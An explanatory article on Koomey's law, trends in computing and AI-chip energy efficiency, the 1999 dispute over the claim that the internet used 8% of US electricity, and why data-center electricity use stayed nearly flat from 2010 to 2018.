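# Koomey's law, computing efficiency and past forecasts of IT electricity demand

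## Koomey's law and how efficiency and demand set electricity use

Koomey's law is the observation that the number of computations a computer can perform with one kilowatt-hour (kWh) of electricity doubled about every 1.57 years from the 1940s to the late 2000s. It is named after Jonathan Koomey, an American energy researcher who published it with three colleagues in 2011. Demand for computing also grew vastly over those decades, which pushed electricity use up while efficiency pushed it down. Forecasters of information technology's electricity demand have to estimate both trends. The relation between them is central to the dispute over a 1999 claim that the internet used 8% of US electricity, and it explains why data centers' electricity use stayed nearly flat from 2010 to 2018.

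### The energy identity

Koomey (2026), in *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers*, a talk to manufacturers in Ohio, writes the relation as an identity:

electricity per year (kWh) = computations per year ÷ computations per kWh

The numerator is service demand, the amount of computing that users ask for in a year, and the denominator is efficiency. Analysts usually give the result for a whole sector or country in terawatt-hours (TWh), where one TWh is a billion kWh. The identity is true by definition, so errors in a forecast can come only from its inputs.

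An office whose machines perform 1,000 units of computing a year at 10 units per kWh uses 100 kWh a year. When efficiency doubles to 20 units per kWh, the office still uses 100 kWh if demand also doubles, but 150 kWh if demand triples and 75 kWh if it grows by half. Modest differences in yearly growth compound over time. If efficiency improves by 40% a year, demand growth of 60% a year raises electricity use almost fourfold in a decade, while demand growth of 25% a year cuts it by two thirds. Koomey regards both efficiency and demand as deeply uncertain, and adds that people often underestimate how fast efficiency improves.

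The two terms can also influence each other, since cheaper computing may lead people to compute more. The rebound effect is the share of an expected energy saving that is lost because the efficiency gain itself increases use. If doubling the office's efficiency should save 50 kWh but prompts 20% more computing, it saves only 40 kWh, a rebound of 20%. A Jevons effect is a rebound above 100%, which means the efficiency gain raises total energy use. Neither includes growth in demand that would have happened anyway, so efficiency and electricity use rising together does not establish a Jevons effect.

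### How Koomey and colleagues measured efficiency

Koomey, Berard and colleagues (2009), in *Assessing Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computation over Time*, an early version of the 2011 article, used a simple ratio:

computations per kWh = computations per hour at full load ÷ kWh consumed in that hour

The series measures efficiency at peak output and starts with ENIAC, the vacuum-tube computer that the US Army announced in 1946. ENIAC drew 150 kilowatts and performed a few hundred calculations a second, according to MIT Technology Review's *A New and Improved Moore's Law* (2011). At 300 calculations a second, that comes to about 7,200 calculations per kWh. The article also used the name "Koomey's law" in its subheading.

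No definition of a "computation" fits both ENIAC and a laptop perfectly. Koomey and colleagues used the measure developed by William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, who had rated more than 200 computers in millions of computations per second. Nordhaus combined several benchmarks (standard test programs) to try to mimic the growing complexity of the tasks that people give to computers. A computation in Koomey's law is therefore a unit of standardized work, not a single addition or one tick of a processor's clock. For 36 machines that Nordhaus had not rated, the team scaled the rating of a machine he had rated by the ratio of the two machines' scores on another benchmark. In the half-dozen cases where they could compare two such benchmarks, the choice of benchmark changed the result by between −8% and +20%, which hardly matters to a trend that spans about twelve orders of magnitude.

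*Assessing trends in the electrical efficiency of computation over time* (Koomey 2010) uses measured power because the rating printed on a computer's power supply is generally two to three times what the machine draws in operation. The early figures come from Army surveys from 1955, 1961 and 1964. For later machines, the team metered old computers where they could find them, including in Microsoft's computer archive and an in-laws' basement. To load a recent machine fully, they opened 15 browser windows in rapid succession. For a handful of machines from around 2001, they had only idle power, so they estimated full-load power by adding 20 watts, the median gap between idle and full load in another set of measurements.

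The ratio excludes the hours that a computer spends idle or asleep, which for most machines is most of the time. The team used full-load efficiency because it is well defined and they could calculate it for a machine of 1950 as well as for one of 2009, and because nobody has data on how people used all these types of computer over the decades.

Across 76 machines from 1946 to 2009, the natural logarithm of computations per kWh rose by 0.440 a year, which means efficiency doubled every 1.57 years (ln 2 / 0.440), or grew by 55% a year. Efficiency doubled every 1.35 years for vacuum-tube computers between 1946 and 1958, although that estimate rests on ten machines, and every 1.49 years for personal computers between 1981 and 2009. The trend is therefore older than the microchip. The fitted line accounts for 98% of the variation, largely because the data span an enormous range. The regression's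 standard error implies that a typical machine lies a factor of about 3.4 above or below the line, and that much scatter can easily hide a change of pace lasting several years.

### Smaller transistors, and the slowdown after 2000

A transistor is a switch that moves electric charge each time it switches. A smaller transistor switches faster because the charge has less distance to cover, and it uses less energy because there is less charge to move. Manufacturers shrank transistors mainly to make each one cheaper, but doing so also made them faster and more efficient. Koomey and colleagues point out that if power per transistor had not fallen with size, the heat on the densely packed silicon would rapidly have become unmanageable. Similarly, in vacuum tubes, smaller size and lower capacitance brought higher speed and lower power.

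In 1974, the engineer Robert Dennard and colleagues worked out how shrinking a transistor affects its power use. The energy of one switch is proportional to the capacitance times the square of the voltage. If a manufacturer shrinks every dimension by a factor of k and lowers the voltage by the same factor, capacitance falls by k and the squared voltage by k², so the energy per switch falls by k³. The transistor can also switch k times as often, so its power falls by k². Its area falls by k² too, so power density (power per unit of area) stays constant, a pattern known as Dennard scaling. With k at about 1.4, the same area of silicon holds twice as many transistors, each 1.4 times as fast, so the chip does 2.8 times the work for the same power.

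These efficiency gains depend on lowering the voltage, which designers could not keep doing. At very low voltages, a transistor leaks current even when it is switched off. Once the voltage stops falling, shrinking transistors by a factor of k reduces the energy per switch only by k, and a faster clock makes the chip hotter. Manufacturers responded by putting several processor cores on each chip, which helped but did not restore the old rate of progress.

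In *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*, Koomey reanalysed the 2011 article's data and found that peak-output efficiency doubled only every 2.6 years after 2000. Koomey attributes the slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling and dates that to "2000 or so"; other accounts put it around 2005. Data from the chipmaker AMD for 2008 to 2016 match the slower trend almost exactly, so the result does not depend on a few unusual machines at the end of the original sample.

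In a 2016 Electronic Design article, Koomey and Samuel Naffziger of AMD explained how the change affects efficiency over ten years. Doubling every 1.5 years multiplies efficiency by 2^(10/1.5), or about 100, while doubling every 2.5 years multiplies it by 2⁴, or 16. If service demand grew 30-fold over the same decade, electricity use would fall by 70% at the faster rate and nearly double at the slower one.

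### Efficiency in typical use

While most computers sat idle, the slowdown mattered less than these figures suggest. Koomey and Naffziger used a commercial battery-life benchmark to estimate that most computers run at their peak only 1 to 2% of the time. They proposed a second measure, typical-use efficiency, which covers normal use, including time spent idle or asleep. Since nobody records how many computations a laptop performs in a year, they divided an index of its maximum computing output by an index of its average power over the year. This method assumes that people keep faster machines as busy as slower ones. If faster laptops spend more of the year idle, the output index overstates the work done.

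On this measure, the efficiency of AMD's notebook computers doubled about every 1.7 years from 2008 to 2016. For servers, Koomey and Naffziger used results from SPECpower, an industry benchmark, and took power at 10% utilization as typical of company data centers. Servers' typical-use efficiency doubled every 1.7 years between 2009 and 2016, while their peak-output efficiency doubled every 2.9 years. AMD has an interest in the notebook figures, which it supplied, but the similar benchmark result supports them. In *Our article, “Efficiency's brief reprieve”*, Koomey (2015) had projected from AMD data that typical-use efficiency would double about every 1.5 years between 2008 and 2020. In 2014, AMD set a goal of a 25-fold gain for its mobile processors by 2020, and it later reported a 31.7-fold gain.

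Savings from cutting idle power are limited. A hypothetical laptop draws 50 watts when computing, which it does 2% of the time, and 10 watts otherwise. Its average power is 1 watt from computing plus 9.8 watts from idling, or 10.8 watts. Cutting the idle draw to 1 watt lowers the average to about 2 watts, a more than fivefold gain with no improvement in peak-output efficiency. Eliminating the remaining idle draw would only halve that average, and any further savings would have to come from using less energy for computing. In 2016 Koomey and Naffziger expected laptops to reach this point within the next decade.

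A machine that is busy all day starts out close to that point. If the same hardware computes 80% of the time, it averages 42 watts, of which idling accounts for 2. Koomey and Naffziger noted that the servers of Google, Microsoft and Amazon run at much higher utilization than those of ordinary companies, and that their efficiency was therefore improving at roughly the slower, peak-output rate. Supercomputers provide a rough check. According to *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025), the best efficiency in the Green500, a ranking of supercomputers by performance per watt, rose from 4.5 billion operations per second per watt in late 2013 to 65.39 billion in 2023, which is a doubling about every 2.5 years.

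### AI chips

Peak-output efficiency is also the more relevant measure for the chips that train and run AI models, because these chips are expensive and their owners try to keep them busy. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) or special-purpose designs such as Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). The original study does not cover these chips. Where a computer in the sample had a powerful graphics card, Koomey and colleagues counted the card's electricity use but not its computations, and left the subject to later research.

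*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 16-bit performance per watt grew by 55.4% a year from 2007 to 2025, based on NVIDIA's top-performing data-center GPU of each year. This is a doubling every 1.57 years, which is by coincidence the same figure as in Koomey's law, although the two measures differ. Koomey and colleagues divided benchmark performance by the measured power of a whole computer, while Del Sozzo and colleagues divided a chip's maximum specified speed by its rated power. A GPU may not reach that speed on real work.

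Changes in numerical precision complicate the comparison further. Precision is the number of bits a chip uses to represent each number, and halving it usually doubles the number of operations per second. NVIDIA's chips had no 16-bit hardware before 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues used the 32-bit speed for the earlier ones. One of the eleven or twelve doublings in their trend therefore came from switching to shorter numbers, and without it the doubling time would be nearer 1.7 years. They object more strongly to "Huang's law", named after NVIDIA's chief executive, which compares the 16-bit speed of a 2016 chip with the 4-bit speed of a 2024 one. By that comparison, performance doubles every 0.8 years, but this rate cannot continue because precision cannot be reduced indefinitely.

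Other recent studies make it possible to separate the two kinds of progress. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fits trends to rated power per unit of peak speed for data-center GPUs, once at 16 bits and once at the lowest precision each chip supports. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports a 29.3-fold gain in peak performance per rated watt between Google's 2017 and 2025 designs, but the newer chip gets half its speed advantage from 8-bit arithmetic. An older estimate, Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), covers leading GPUs and TPUs. The doubling times for the first two studies are calculated from their published rates and ratios.

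| Chips | Period | Doubling time at 16 bits | Doubling time with falling precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top NVIDIA data-center GPUs (Del Sozzo and colleagues) | 2007–2025 | 1.57 years (32-bit before 2016) | – |
| Data-center GPUs (Zheng and colleagues) | 2016–2024 | 1.9 years | 1.3 years |
| Google TPUs (Jouppi and colleagues) | 2017–2025 | 2.1 years | 1.6 years |
| Leading GPUs and TPUs (Epoch AI) | to 2024 | 2 years | – |

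At constant precision, AI chips have improved faster than general-purpose computers did after 2000, and probably somewhat more slowly than computers did before. This may overstate the most recent gains. According to Zheng and colleagues, a trillion 16-bit operations took 14.14 joules on NVIDIA's P100 of 2016, 1.28 joules on the A100 of 2020 and 0.44 joules on the B200 of 2024. Efficiency rose elevenfold in the first four years but less than threefold in the next four, when it doubled every 2.6 years. Between the P100 and the A100, NVIDIA introduced Tensor Cores, circuits dedicated to the matrix multiplications that dominate AI work, which is a change a manufacturer can make only once. Three chips are weak evidence of a slowdown, but they are a reason to be cautious about assuming the faster rate will continue.

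Rated efficiency may also improve faster than efficiency in actual use. Ironwood, Google's 2025 chip, has 5.6 times the peak performance per rated watt of the company's 2023 design. Jouppi and colleagues report that operational carbon emissions per operation actually performed fell by a factor of about 3.7 between the two. If the electricity was equally clean for both, efficiency in use improved about two thirds as much as rated efficiency.

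Manufacturers' own figures are higher still. AMD reports that its AI-training and supercomputing nodes became 38.5 times as efficient between 2020 and 2025, which means efficiency doubled in less than a year on average. It also estimates a further fourfold gain for whole racks from 2024 to mid-2026. The rack figure combines measured data with modeled estimates, according to StorageReview's *AMD AI Energy Efficiency Up 4x Since 2024*. Improvements to networking and software may well make a system's efficiency grow faster than a chip's. Still, a company's results for configurations it chose are weaker evidence than a trend across many products.

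Physics sets a minimum energy for computing, but current chips are far above it. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. The B200's rated energy per operation is about 150 million times that amount, but a 16-bit operation erases many bits, so the room for improvement is correspondingly smaller.

### Power per machine and the number of machines

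Koomey's law describes how much energy a computation takes. It doesn't determine how much electricity one computer uses, or how much all computers use together. A machine's power at full load equals its performance divided by its efficiency. In the personal-computer era, performance per machine doubled every 1.45 years and computations per kWh doubled every 1.49 years, so a new PC was faster than an old one but drew about as much power at full load. Koomey and colleagues concluded that, other things being equal, the electricity use of PCs should follow the number of PCs, which rose from 23 million in 1985 to about 1.2 billion in 2008.

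The paper also described changes that reduced the power computers used. Laptops, which used a third to a fifth of the power of comparable desktops, were replacing them, flat screens had replaced cathode-ray tubes, and the US government's Energy Star program had pushed manufacturers to reduce idle power. Computations per kWh at full load do not reflect any of these changes.

The performance of AI hardware has grown faster than its efficiency, so each machine draws more power. The power draw of NVIDIA's top data-center GPU rose from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 watts in 2025, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. Between 2017 and 2025, the peak performance of a full Google TPU supercomputer grew about 3,600-fold and its performance per watt 29.3-fold, so its rated power grew 123-fold. Most of that increase came from putting 9,216 chips in a system instead of 256, and the rest from chips that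 each draw more than three times as much power.

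## The 1999 claim that the internet used 8% of US electricity

In May 1999, Forbes published "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming", by its columnist Peter Huber and the energy analyst Mark Mills. They estimated that the internet used 290 TWh a year, about 8% of US electricity, and that computers and chips of all kinds used about 13%. They thought it reasonable to project that the digital economy would use half of the grid's power within a decade. That December, Koomey and four colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory recalculated the internet estimate and got a figure about one eighth as large. The 8% figure still circulated for years, and Mills has never withdrawn the argument behind it.

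### Huber and Mills's case

The article appears in full in *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (1999), a collection of emails and letters between Mills and Lovins, one of the article's first critics. Huber and Mills argued that demand for computing was growing much faster than chip efficiency, so electricity use had to rise. They wrote that web traffic was doubling every three months, and that total demand was outrunning even gains like those of Cisco's newest router, which handled 16 times the traffic of its predecessor on the same power. They also cited a chip-industry projection that a leading chip's power draw would rise from 90 to 175 watts in about a decade.

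Their other main point was that users don't see most of the internet's equipment. They estimated that for every device on a desk, there were two or three more in the network, such as hubs, routers and remote servers. They wrote that a large web company needed about a megawatt, a typical PC and its peripherals took 1,000 watts, the average user was online 12 hours a week, and making a PC took about as much electricity as running it for a year. Their total of 290 TWh came from at least 100 million devices on the internet, each using hundreds to thousands of kWh a year. By their estimate, a billion PCs online worldwide would need as much electricity as the whole United States then used.

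Mills gave the supporting calculations in a report, *The Internet Begins with Coal*, for the Greening Earth Society, where Mills was science advisor. The Western Fuels Association, a consortium of electric utilities and coal-mining companies, had created the society, according to American Scientist's *The Computer and the Dynamo* (2001). The report's cover named the sponsor, but the Forbes article did not. A sponsor's interest does not make an estimate wrong, as American Scientist noted, though it is a reason to check the evidence. The critics also had a sponsor, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which ran the Energy Star program and had requested the Berkeley review.

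### The Berkeley recalculation

In *Memo to Skip Laitner of EPA*, Koomey, Kawamoto and colleagues (1999) re-estimated the eight categories in Mills's report, which add up to 295 TWh. They kept most of Mills's equipment counts but replaced the figures for power and hours of use that they could check. Their total was 36 TWh, or about 1% of US electricity use.

| Category | Mills (TWh a year) | Berkeley memo (TWh a year) | Main corrections |
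|---|---|---|---|
| Mainframes of major web companies | 72 | 5.5 | 19.2 kW each, not 250 kW |
| Smaller web servers | 52 | 2.1 | Five sites per server; 0.3 kW, not 1.5 kW |
| Telephone central offices | 43 | 4.8 | Electricity per minute of calls |
| Office PCs | 44 | 7.2 | 200 W, not 1,000 W; fewer hours |
| Home PCs | 31 | 5.0 | 200 W, not 1,000 W; fewer hours |
| Internet routers | 16 | 4.8 | 0.3 kW, not 1 kW |
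| Routers in local and private networks | 8 | 0.4 | 0.05 kW, not 1 kW |
| Manufacturing | 29 | 6.0 | 300 kWh per PC, not 1,500 kWh |
| Total | 295 | 36 | |

The largest correction was to the mainframes, the big central computers that Mills assumed ran the major commercial web sites. Mills counted 33,000 of them, each drawing 250 kW around the clock:

33,000 × 250 kW × 8,760 hours = 72 TWh

Half of the 250 kW was for the computer and half for cooling. Koomey and colleagues pointed out that 125 kW was close to the draw of their laboratory's new supercomputer, which used 150 kW, had about 600 processors and was among the most powerful in the world. The industry statistics behind Mills's count, by contrast, included any computer costing more than $350,000. As a typical new mainframe they took an IBM model that Mills had also cited, with a rated power of up to 6.4 kW. They halved that to estimate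 actual power, multiplied the resulting 3.2 kW by four to allow for peripheral equipment, and added 50% for cooling, which gave 19.2 kW:

33,000 × 19.2 kW × 8,760 hours = 5.5 TWh

Mills based his estimates in several categories on rated power, which overstates actual use two- to threefold. He also tended to treat the largest model as typical. Cisco's top routers were rated at 1.5 to 2 kW, but a Cisco engineer told Amory Lovins, an energy analyst at the Rocky Mountain Institute, that the company had sold perhaps several thousand of them. It had made more than a million of an older model rated at 40 watts.

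In the web-server line, Mills counted web sites as servers, although one server can host many sites. He took 70% of a worldwide figure of 5 million sites and rounded it up to 4 million servers. When Mills later defended the number with a survey by the internet firm Netcraft, Koomey replied that Netcraft counted each domain name as a separate "server", even when many shared a machine. One internet provider that the Berkeley team visited had hundreds of sites on each computer.

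For PCs, the team started with a recent machine that averaged about 40 watts, then added 90 watts for a 17-inch monitor and at most 8 for a share of an office laser printer. They allowed 200 watts in all, which they considered generous. Brian Hayes, who wrote the American Scientist article, got similar results at home with a borrowed meter. A computer rated at 400 watts drew about 50, and the whole desk, including the monitor, typically drew 150 to 170 watts while he worked.

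Mills's 1,000 watts covered both the desktop PC and equipment elsewhere on the network. A footnote in the report cited a manufacturer's online tool that put the PC at 205 watts, and Mills assigned the rest to the other equipment. He did not itemize this remainder, which made up four fifths of the figure. Lovins objected that this risked counting the same equipment twice, because servers and routers had their own lines in the table. Hayes noted that two or three hidden devices for each of 100 million PCs would mean 200 to 300 million devices, but Mills's own tables had only 7 million routers and web servers.

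### How firm the lower figure is

The memo contains guesses of its own, and Koomey and colleagues called its results preliminary. They assumed five web sites per server and a fourfold allowance for mainframe peripherals. For time spent online, they used seven hours a week, the midpoint between surveys that ranged from two to twelve. They based the estimate for telephone offices on one company's figure of 3.3 kWh per thousand minutes of calls. They also kept Mills's assumption that a tenth of other companies' mainframes only served web sites, because they had no data to challenge it.

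Most of these choices probably made the total too high. The manufacturing figure, for instance, was an explicit upper bound, and Koomey later concluded that the figure for office PCs should have been 4 TWh, not 7.2. Even if the true total were double the memo's, it would be 72 TWh, or about 2% of US electricity.

A more basic difficulty was deciding what to count. People bought home computers to write letters and keep accounts as well as to go online, and offices had even more reasons to own them, so any division of a PC's electricity between the internet and other uses was arbitrary. Some internet use also replaced other uses of electricity, such as fax machines and television. For these reasons, Koomey refused Mills permission to quote the laboratory as estimating that the internet used 1%. Koomey would say only that Mills's estimate of direct use was about eight times too high, and recommended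 measuring all office and network equipment instead.

### Mills's replies

Lovins and others attacked Mills's estimate in the summer of 1999 without offering a total of their own, and the Berkeley group's last full survey of office equipment dated from 1995, before most of the internet's growth. Mills reasonably complained to Lovins that discussion could progress only once both sides had put forward complete numbers. Lovins answered that the burden of proof lay with whoever made the claim, and that critics need only show its assumptions to be false. This was logically right, but it left the public with no alternative to Mills's estimate.

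Mills also argued that a PC's wattage mattered less than its yearly consumption. A 1,000-watt machine used 12 hours a week consumes about 620 kWh a year, nearly the same as a 150-watt machine left on half the time, which consumes about 660. But the second figure includes all the hours when nobody is using the internet, and Mills had set out to measure only the electricity used for the internet. It is also higher than the evidence on total use supports. Koomey (2000), in *Rebuttal to Testimony on 'Kyoto and the Internet'*, put an office PC and monitor at about 400 kWh a year for all purposes and a home PC at little more than 100.

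Mills also used federal survey data. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US government's energy statistics agency, had reported 98 TWh for office equipment in commercial buildings in 1995. Mills attributed all of it to the 43 million PCs in those buildings and argued that, after several years of rapid growth, 300 TWh for the whole internet was plausible. Lovins divided the 98 TWh by the 43 million PCs and got 2,279 kWh per machine, which would require each PC to draw 912 watts throughout a normal working year. This was too high because, according to the agency's notes, the 98 TWh also covered mainframes, copiers, typewriters and cash registers. The 43 million also included simple terminals.

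In February 2000, Mills defended the estimate before a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. He described the method as "sequential approximation", a way to reach the right order of magnitude without a full inventory, much as one might estimate a stadium crowd from the hot dogs and soft drinks sold. Koomey replied that such an estimate is only as good as its assumptions. Rough estimates often work because errors in different directions partly cancel, but all eight categories in Mills's table were too high, by factors of roughly 3 to 25.

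Mills also told the subcommittee that most of the internet's equipment was not listed separately in official statistics but hidden in an "other" category of commercial electricity use, which exceeded 300 TWh. According to Koomey, just under two thirds of that category was an accounting adjustment that made the agency's figures add up. That left little more than 100 TWh, which also included the electricity used by medical equipment, service stations and cash machines. This was too little to accommodate the roughly 220 TWh that Mills had placed there, over three quarters of his 290 TWh estimate for the internet.

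In June 2000, Koomey's group finished the complete count that Mills had asked for. It estimated that all US office equipment, including copiers and fax machines, used 71 TWh a year. Routers and switches used another 3 TWh and telephone central offices 12 TWh, for a total of 86 TWh, or 2.6% of US consumption of 3,300 TWh. Manufacturing the equipment added at most 21 TWh, which brought the share to 3.2%. Mills's corresponding figure for the digital economy was 13%.

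This count also avoids the problem of deciding how much of the equipment's electricity use to attribute to the internet. If all the equipment together used about 3% of US electricity, the internet could not have used 8%. Mills objected that the estimates omitted millions of other network devices, such as wireless base stations, but gave no figure for their consumption. A later study for the US Department of Energy estimated that the country's cellular sites used about 2.3 TWh in 2000, far less than the difference between 3% and 8% of US electricity.

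### The test against national electricity sales

If computing had grown as fast as Mills believed, the growth should have shown up in national electricity statistics. Koomey cited congressional testimony by Jay Hakes, the head of the EIA, that retail electricity sales grew 2.6% a year from 1985 to 1995 but only 2.1% a year afterward, even though the economy was growing faster. The slowdown alone proves little, because demand from other uses could have weakened while demand from computing surged. Koomey accepted that it would take several more years of data to settle the question from these statistics.

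Mills told Lovins that, in the model behind the report, all computers used about 6% of national electricity in 1995 and 13% in 1998. On a total of about 3,300 TWh, that is an increase of roughly 240 TWh in three years. At 2.1% a year, total sales would have grown by only about 200 TWh, so all other uses combined would have had to shrink during an economic boom. Joseph Romm, a former US energy official, made a similar objection in July 1999 based on electricity sales to buildings.

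### How the figure spread

By the time Koomey published the rebuttal in August 2000, the 8% figure was close to common knowledge. The next month George W. Bush, then running for president, used it in a Michigan speech on energy policy, as Interactive Week reported that December. Newspapers, a computer-society magazine and witnesses before Congress repeated it, and the Doonesbury comic strip picked it up from Bush. According to *Network electricity use associated with wireless personal digital assistants* (Koomey, Chong and colleagues, 2003), at least six investment banks based stock recommendations on the estimates.

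Power shortages in California and the heavy loads that new data centers were placing on some local grids helped make the claim believable. Seattle's utility expected a handful of new data centers to add about 250 megawatts within two years, nearly a quarter of its average load. Steven Taub, an analyst at Cambridge Energy Research Associates, thought the Berkeley figure was much closer to the truth, and suggested that people believed the 8% partly because they kept hearing it from different sources. Karl Stahlkopf of the Electric Power Research Institute also considered the 8% figure too high, but credited Huber and Mills with seeing early how much digital equipment would depend on uninterrupted power. Mills told Interactive Week that the exact share, "5 or 6 or 8 percent", was no longer worth debating.

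Mills also claimed in this period that a handheld computer with wireless internet access used as much electricity as a refrigerator, about 1,000 to 2,000 kWh a year, when its share of the network was included. He never published his method. Koomey and colleagues divided the network's electricity in proportion to data traffic. The average user of a wireless Palm handheld transferred about 0.1 megabytes a month in 2000, which made the device's share about 0.5 kWh a year. For the heaviest users, it was about 7 kWh.

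In 2013, Mills published a sequel, *The Cloud Begins with Coal*. Koomey has objected to the revival of such claims in a blog post, *Wild claims about electricity used by computers that just won't die*, which lists the documents from the earlier dispute for journalists unfamiliar with it.

### Early, or wrong?

Mills's defenders argue that events have confirmed his central idea. Marlo Lewis titled a 2009 blog post "Mark Mills: Prophet in His Own Time?" The growth of AI data centers has made that defense more persuasive, and Mills now runs a research institute, the National Center for Energy Analytics, that studies their power needs. The institute's *The Rise of AI* projects that AI will require 75 to 100 gigawatts of new US generating capacity by 2030.

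In *Testimony of Mark P. Mills*, Mills (2025) gave a House subcommittee the current version of the argument, which is that computing's electricity use has risen because computing has become more efficient. He argued that a single smartphone with the efficiency of a 1984 computer would use more power than the congressional office building, so without the gains there would not be billions of phones or thousands of data centers. According to an article attached to the testimony, over a century of computing and communications, "demand for bytes has grown far faster than engineers can improve efficiency". Mills sees no evidence that this will change. In a 2024 interview, Lux Capital's *The energy economics of our civilization's digital cathedrals*, he offered to bet two gold coins to one that the pattern would hold over any five years.

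Growth a quarter of a century later cannot make the estimate for 1998 correct, because it described only that year. According to direct counts, all the relevant equipment used about 3% of US electricity, and Mills has not produced an inventory that supports a higher figure.

The forecast of half of US electricity within a decade was also far too high. In 2010, data centers used about 2% of US electricity, according to a 2026 presentation at a conference of NASEO, the association of state energy officials. That figure leaves out PCs and telephone networks, but they would have had to account for nearly all of the other 48 percentage points for the forecast to be right. Mills's report had more cautiously forecast 30 to 50% within two decades, and neither the report nor the article explained how the share would rise from 13% to either level. In his testimony, Mills now describes the same period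 as a two-decade "interregnum" without growth in US electricity demand. Lovins (2025) cites the episode as a warning against building too many power plants for AI.

Mills has a better case on the long-run direction. Asked in 2000 where the internet's electricity demand would go, he answered "Up", and data centers are now a major source of new US demand. But Koomey's answer, "Not necessarily", was not a prediction of decline, and that same year he calculated that data centers alone might use slightly more than 1% of US electricity by 2005. Both men expected data centers to grow. They disagreed about whether demand for computing must always grow faster than efficiency. Data centers' nearly flat electricity use from 2010 to 2018 is evidence against Mills on that point, at least over periods as short as the five years in the proposed bet.

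## Why data-center electricity use stayed nearly flat from 2010 to 2018

Data centers house the servers, storage drives and network equipment behind websites, company software and cloud services. Their electricity use roughly doubled between 2000 and 2005, and several widely cited studies expected steep growth to continue as people stored and streamed more data. However, *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues, 2020, in Science) reports that the world's data centers used only 6% more electricity in 2018 than in 2010, rising from 194 TWh to 205 TWh, while the traffic they handled rose elevenfold. Koomey, one of its five authors, gives these figures in *Our article on changes in data center electricity use* (2020).

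### Forecasts that scaled electricity with traffic

The best-known of the steeper forecasts came from two researchers at Huawei, the Chinese technology company. Andrae and Edler (2015), in *On Global Electricity Usage of Communication Technology*, started from data centers' electricity use in 2010 and projected it to 2030 from two yearly rates. In simplified form:

electricity after n years = electricity in 2010 × (1 + traffic growth)ⁿ × (1 − efficiency improvement)ⁿ

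In Andrae and Edler's middle scenario, traffic grows by about 25% a year and data centers use 2,967 TWh in 2030, or 7.5% of the world's electricity, according to IIR's *Data centres electricity consumption expected to soar by 2030*. Data centers' share in 2010 was about 1%. Andrae and Edler's figure of 51% of the world's electricity in 2030 came from their worst case and covered all communication technology, including televisions, phones and the manufacture of equipment.

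Such a forecast is extremely sensitive to the assumed rate of efficiency improvement. If traffic grows by 25% a year and electricity per unit of traffic falls by 5% a year, the rate in Andrae and Edler's worst case, electricity use rises 31-fold in twenty years. With a 15% annual fall, it rises a little more than threefold, and with a 20% fall, it stays flat. From 2010 to 2018, traffic grew faster than 25% a year, at about 35%, but electricity per unit of traffic fell by about 25% a year. The forecast was too high because it underestimated efficiency gains. Andrae and Edler had noted that Telecom Italia's efficiency was improving by more than 22% a year, but they used that rate only in the best case for wireless networks.

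Traffic is also a poor guide to electricity use. A server draws much of its full power even when nearly idle, and recognizing faces in a video takes far more computing than streaming it. Mytton and Ashtine (2022), in *Sources of data center energy estimates*, point out that telecom operators' traffic jumped when people began working from home during the pandemic, without a matching rise in the operators' energy use. They also criticize Andrae and Edler for capping efficiency gains at 5% a year from 2022 without explaining the number. The Shift Project, a French think tank, built on the same method in a 2019 report that newspapers cited widely.

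In their defense, Andrae and Edler presented scenarios and asked how much efficiency would have to improve to keep electricity use reasonable. Andrae also revised the figures as evidence came in. The 2015 paper gave 345 to 1,200 TWh for data centers in 2020, while Andrae's 2020 update gave 196 to 299 TWh, according to Kamiya and Coroamă's *Data Centre Energy Use* (2025), a review of more than 100 publications. People kept citing the older numbers, as they had the 8% figure for the internet. Data Center Dynamics traced some still in use in 2021 to Andrae, who agreed they were too high.

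### Counting the equipment

A bottom-up estimate multiplies the number of devices by their power and hours of use, as the 1999 Berkeley memo did for most of the internet's equipment. *Data center growth in the United States* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2018) sets out the equations for a US model. The Science team extended this model to the world, with separate assumptions for each region.

The US team began with servers. Sales data from the market-research firm IDC gave the number in use, which the team divided among eleven types of site. These ranged from office closets to hyperscale data centers, the warehouse-size facilities that large cloud companies run. A server's average power depends on its utilization, the share of its capacity in use:

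average power = idle power + utilization × (maximum power − idle power)

In the model, a typical server with two or more processors drew 365 watts at full load in 2010 and 216 watts when idle. At 10% utilization it drew 231 watts, so a nearly idle machine used almost two thirds of its maximum power.

For storage, the team divided total capacity by the capacity of one drive, then multiplied the number of drives by the power of each. For network equipment, they multiplied the number of ports by the power per port. The last step added cooling, lighting and losses in the power supply. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data center's total electricity use divided by that of its computing equipment, so a value of 1.0 would mean no overhead:

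total electricity = (servers + storage + network) × PUE

The team gave small server rooms a PUE of 2.6 in 2010 and hyperscale sites 1.25.

The bottom-up method captures improvements that an extrapolation from traffic misses, but it needs a lot of data. Masanet and Lei (2020), in *How much energy do data centers really use?*, explain that bottom-up studies are therefore rare, and that simpler extrapolations filled the gaps between them. They also test other claims against the Science team's total, including a widely repeated one that equated half an hour of Netflix with driving almost four miles. That comparison relied on the assumption that the data centers serving Netflix used about 370 TWh a year, 1.8 times the Science team's total for all data centers.

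### What became more efficient

The Science team measured data centers' output in compute instances. An instance is one virtual machine or workload running on a physical server. By 2018 the number of instances had reached 6.5 times its 2010 level and storage capacity had grown 26-fold, but the number of servers had risen by only 30%. The change in energy per instance follows directly:

(205 ÷ 194) ÷ 6.5 = 0.16

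Energy per instance therefore fell by about 84% in eight years, or 20% a year. At the 2010 energy use per instance, the instances of 2018 would have needed about 1,260 TWh (194 TWh × 6.5). This figure measures the efficiency gain, not what would have happened without it, because customers would have bought less computing if it had stayed as expensive as in 2010.

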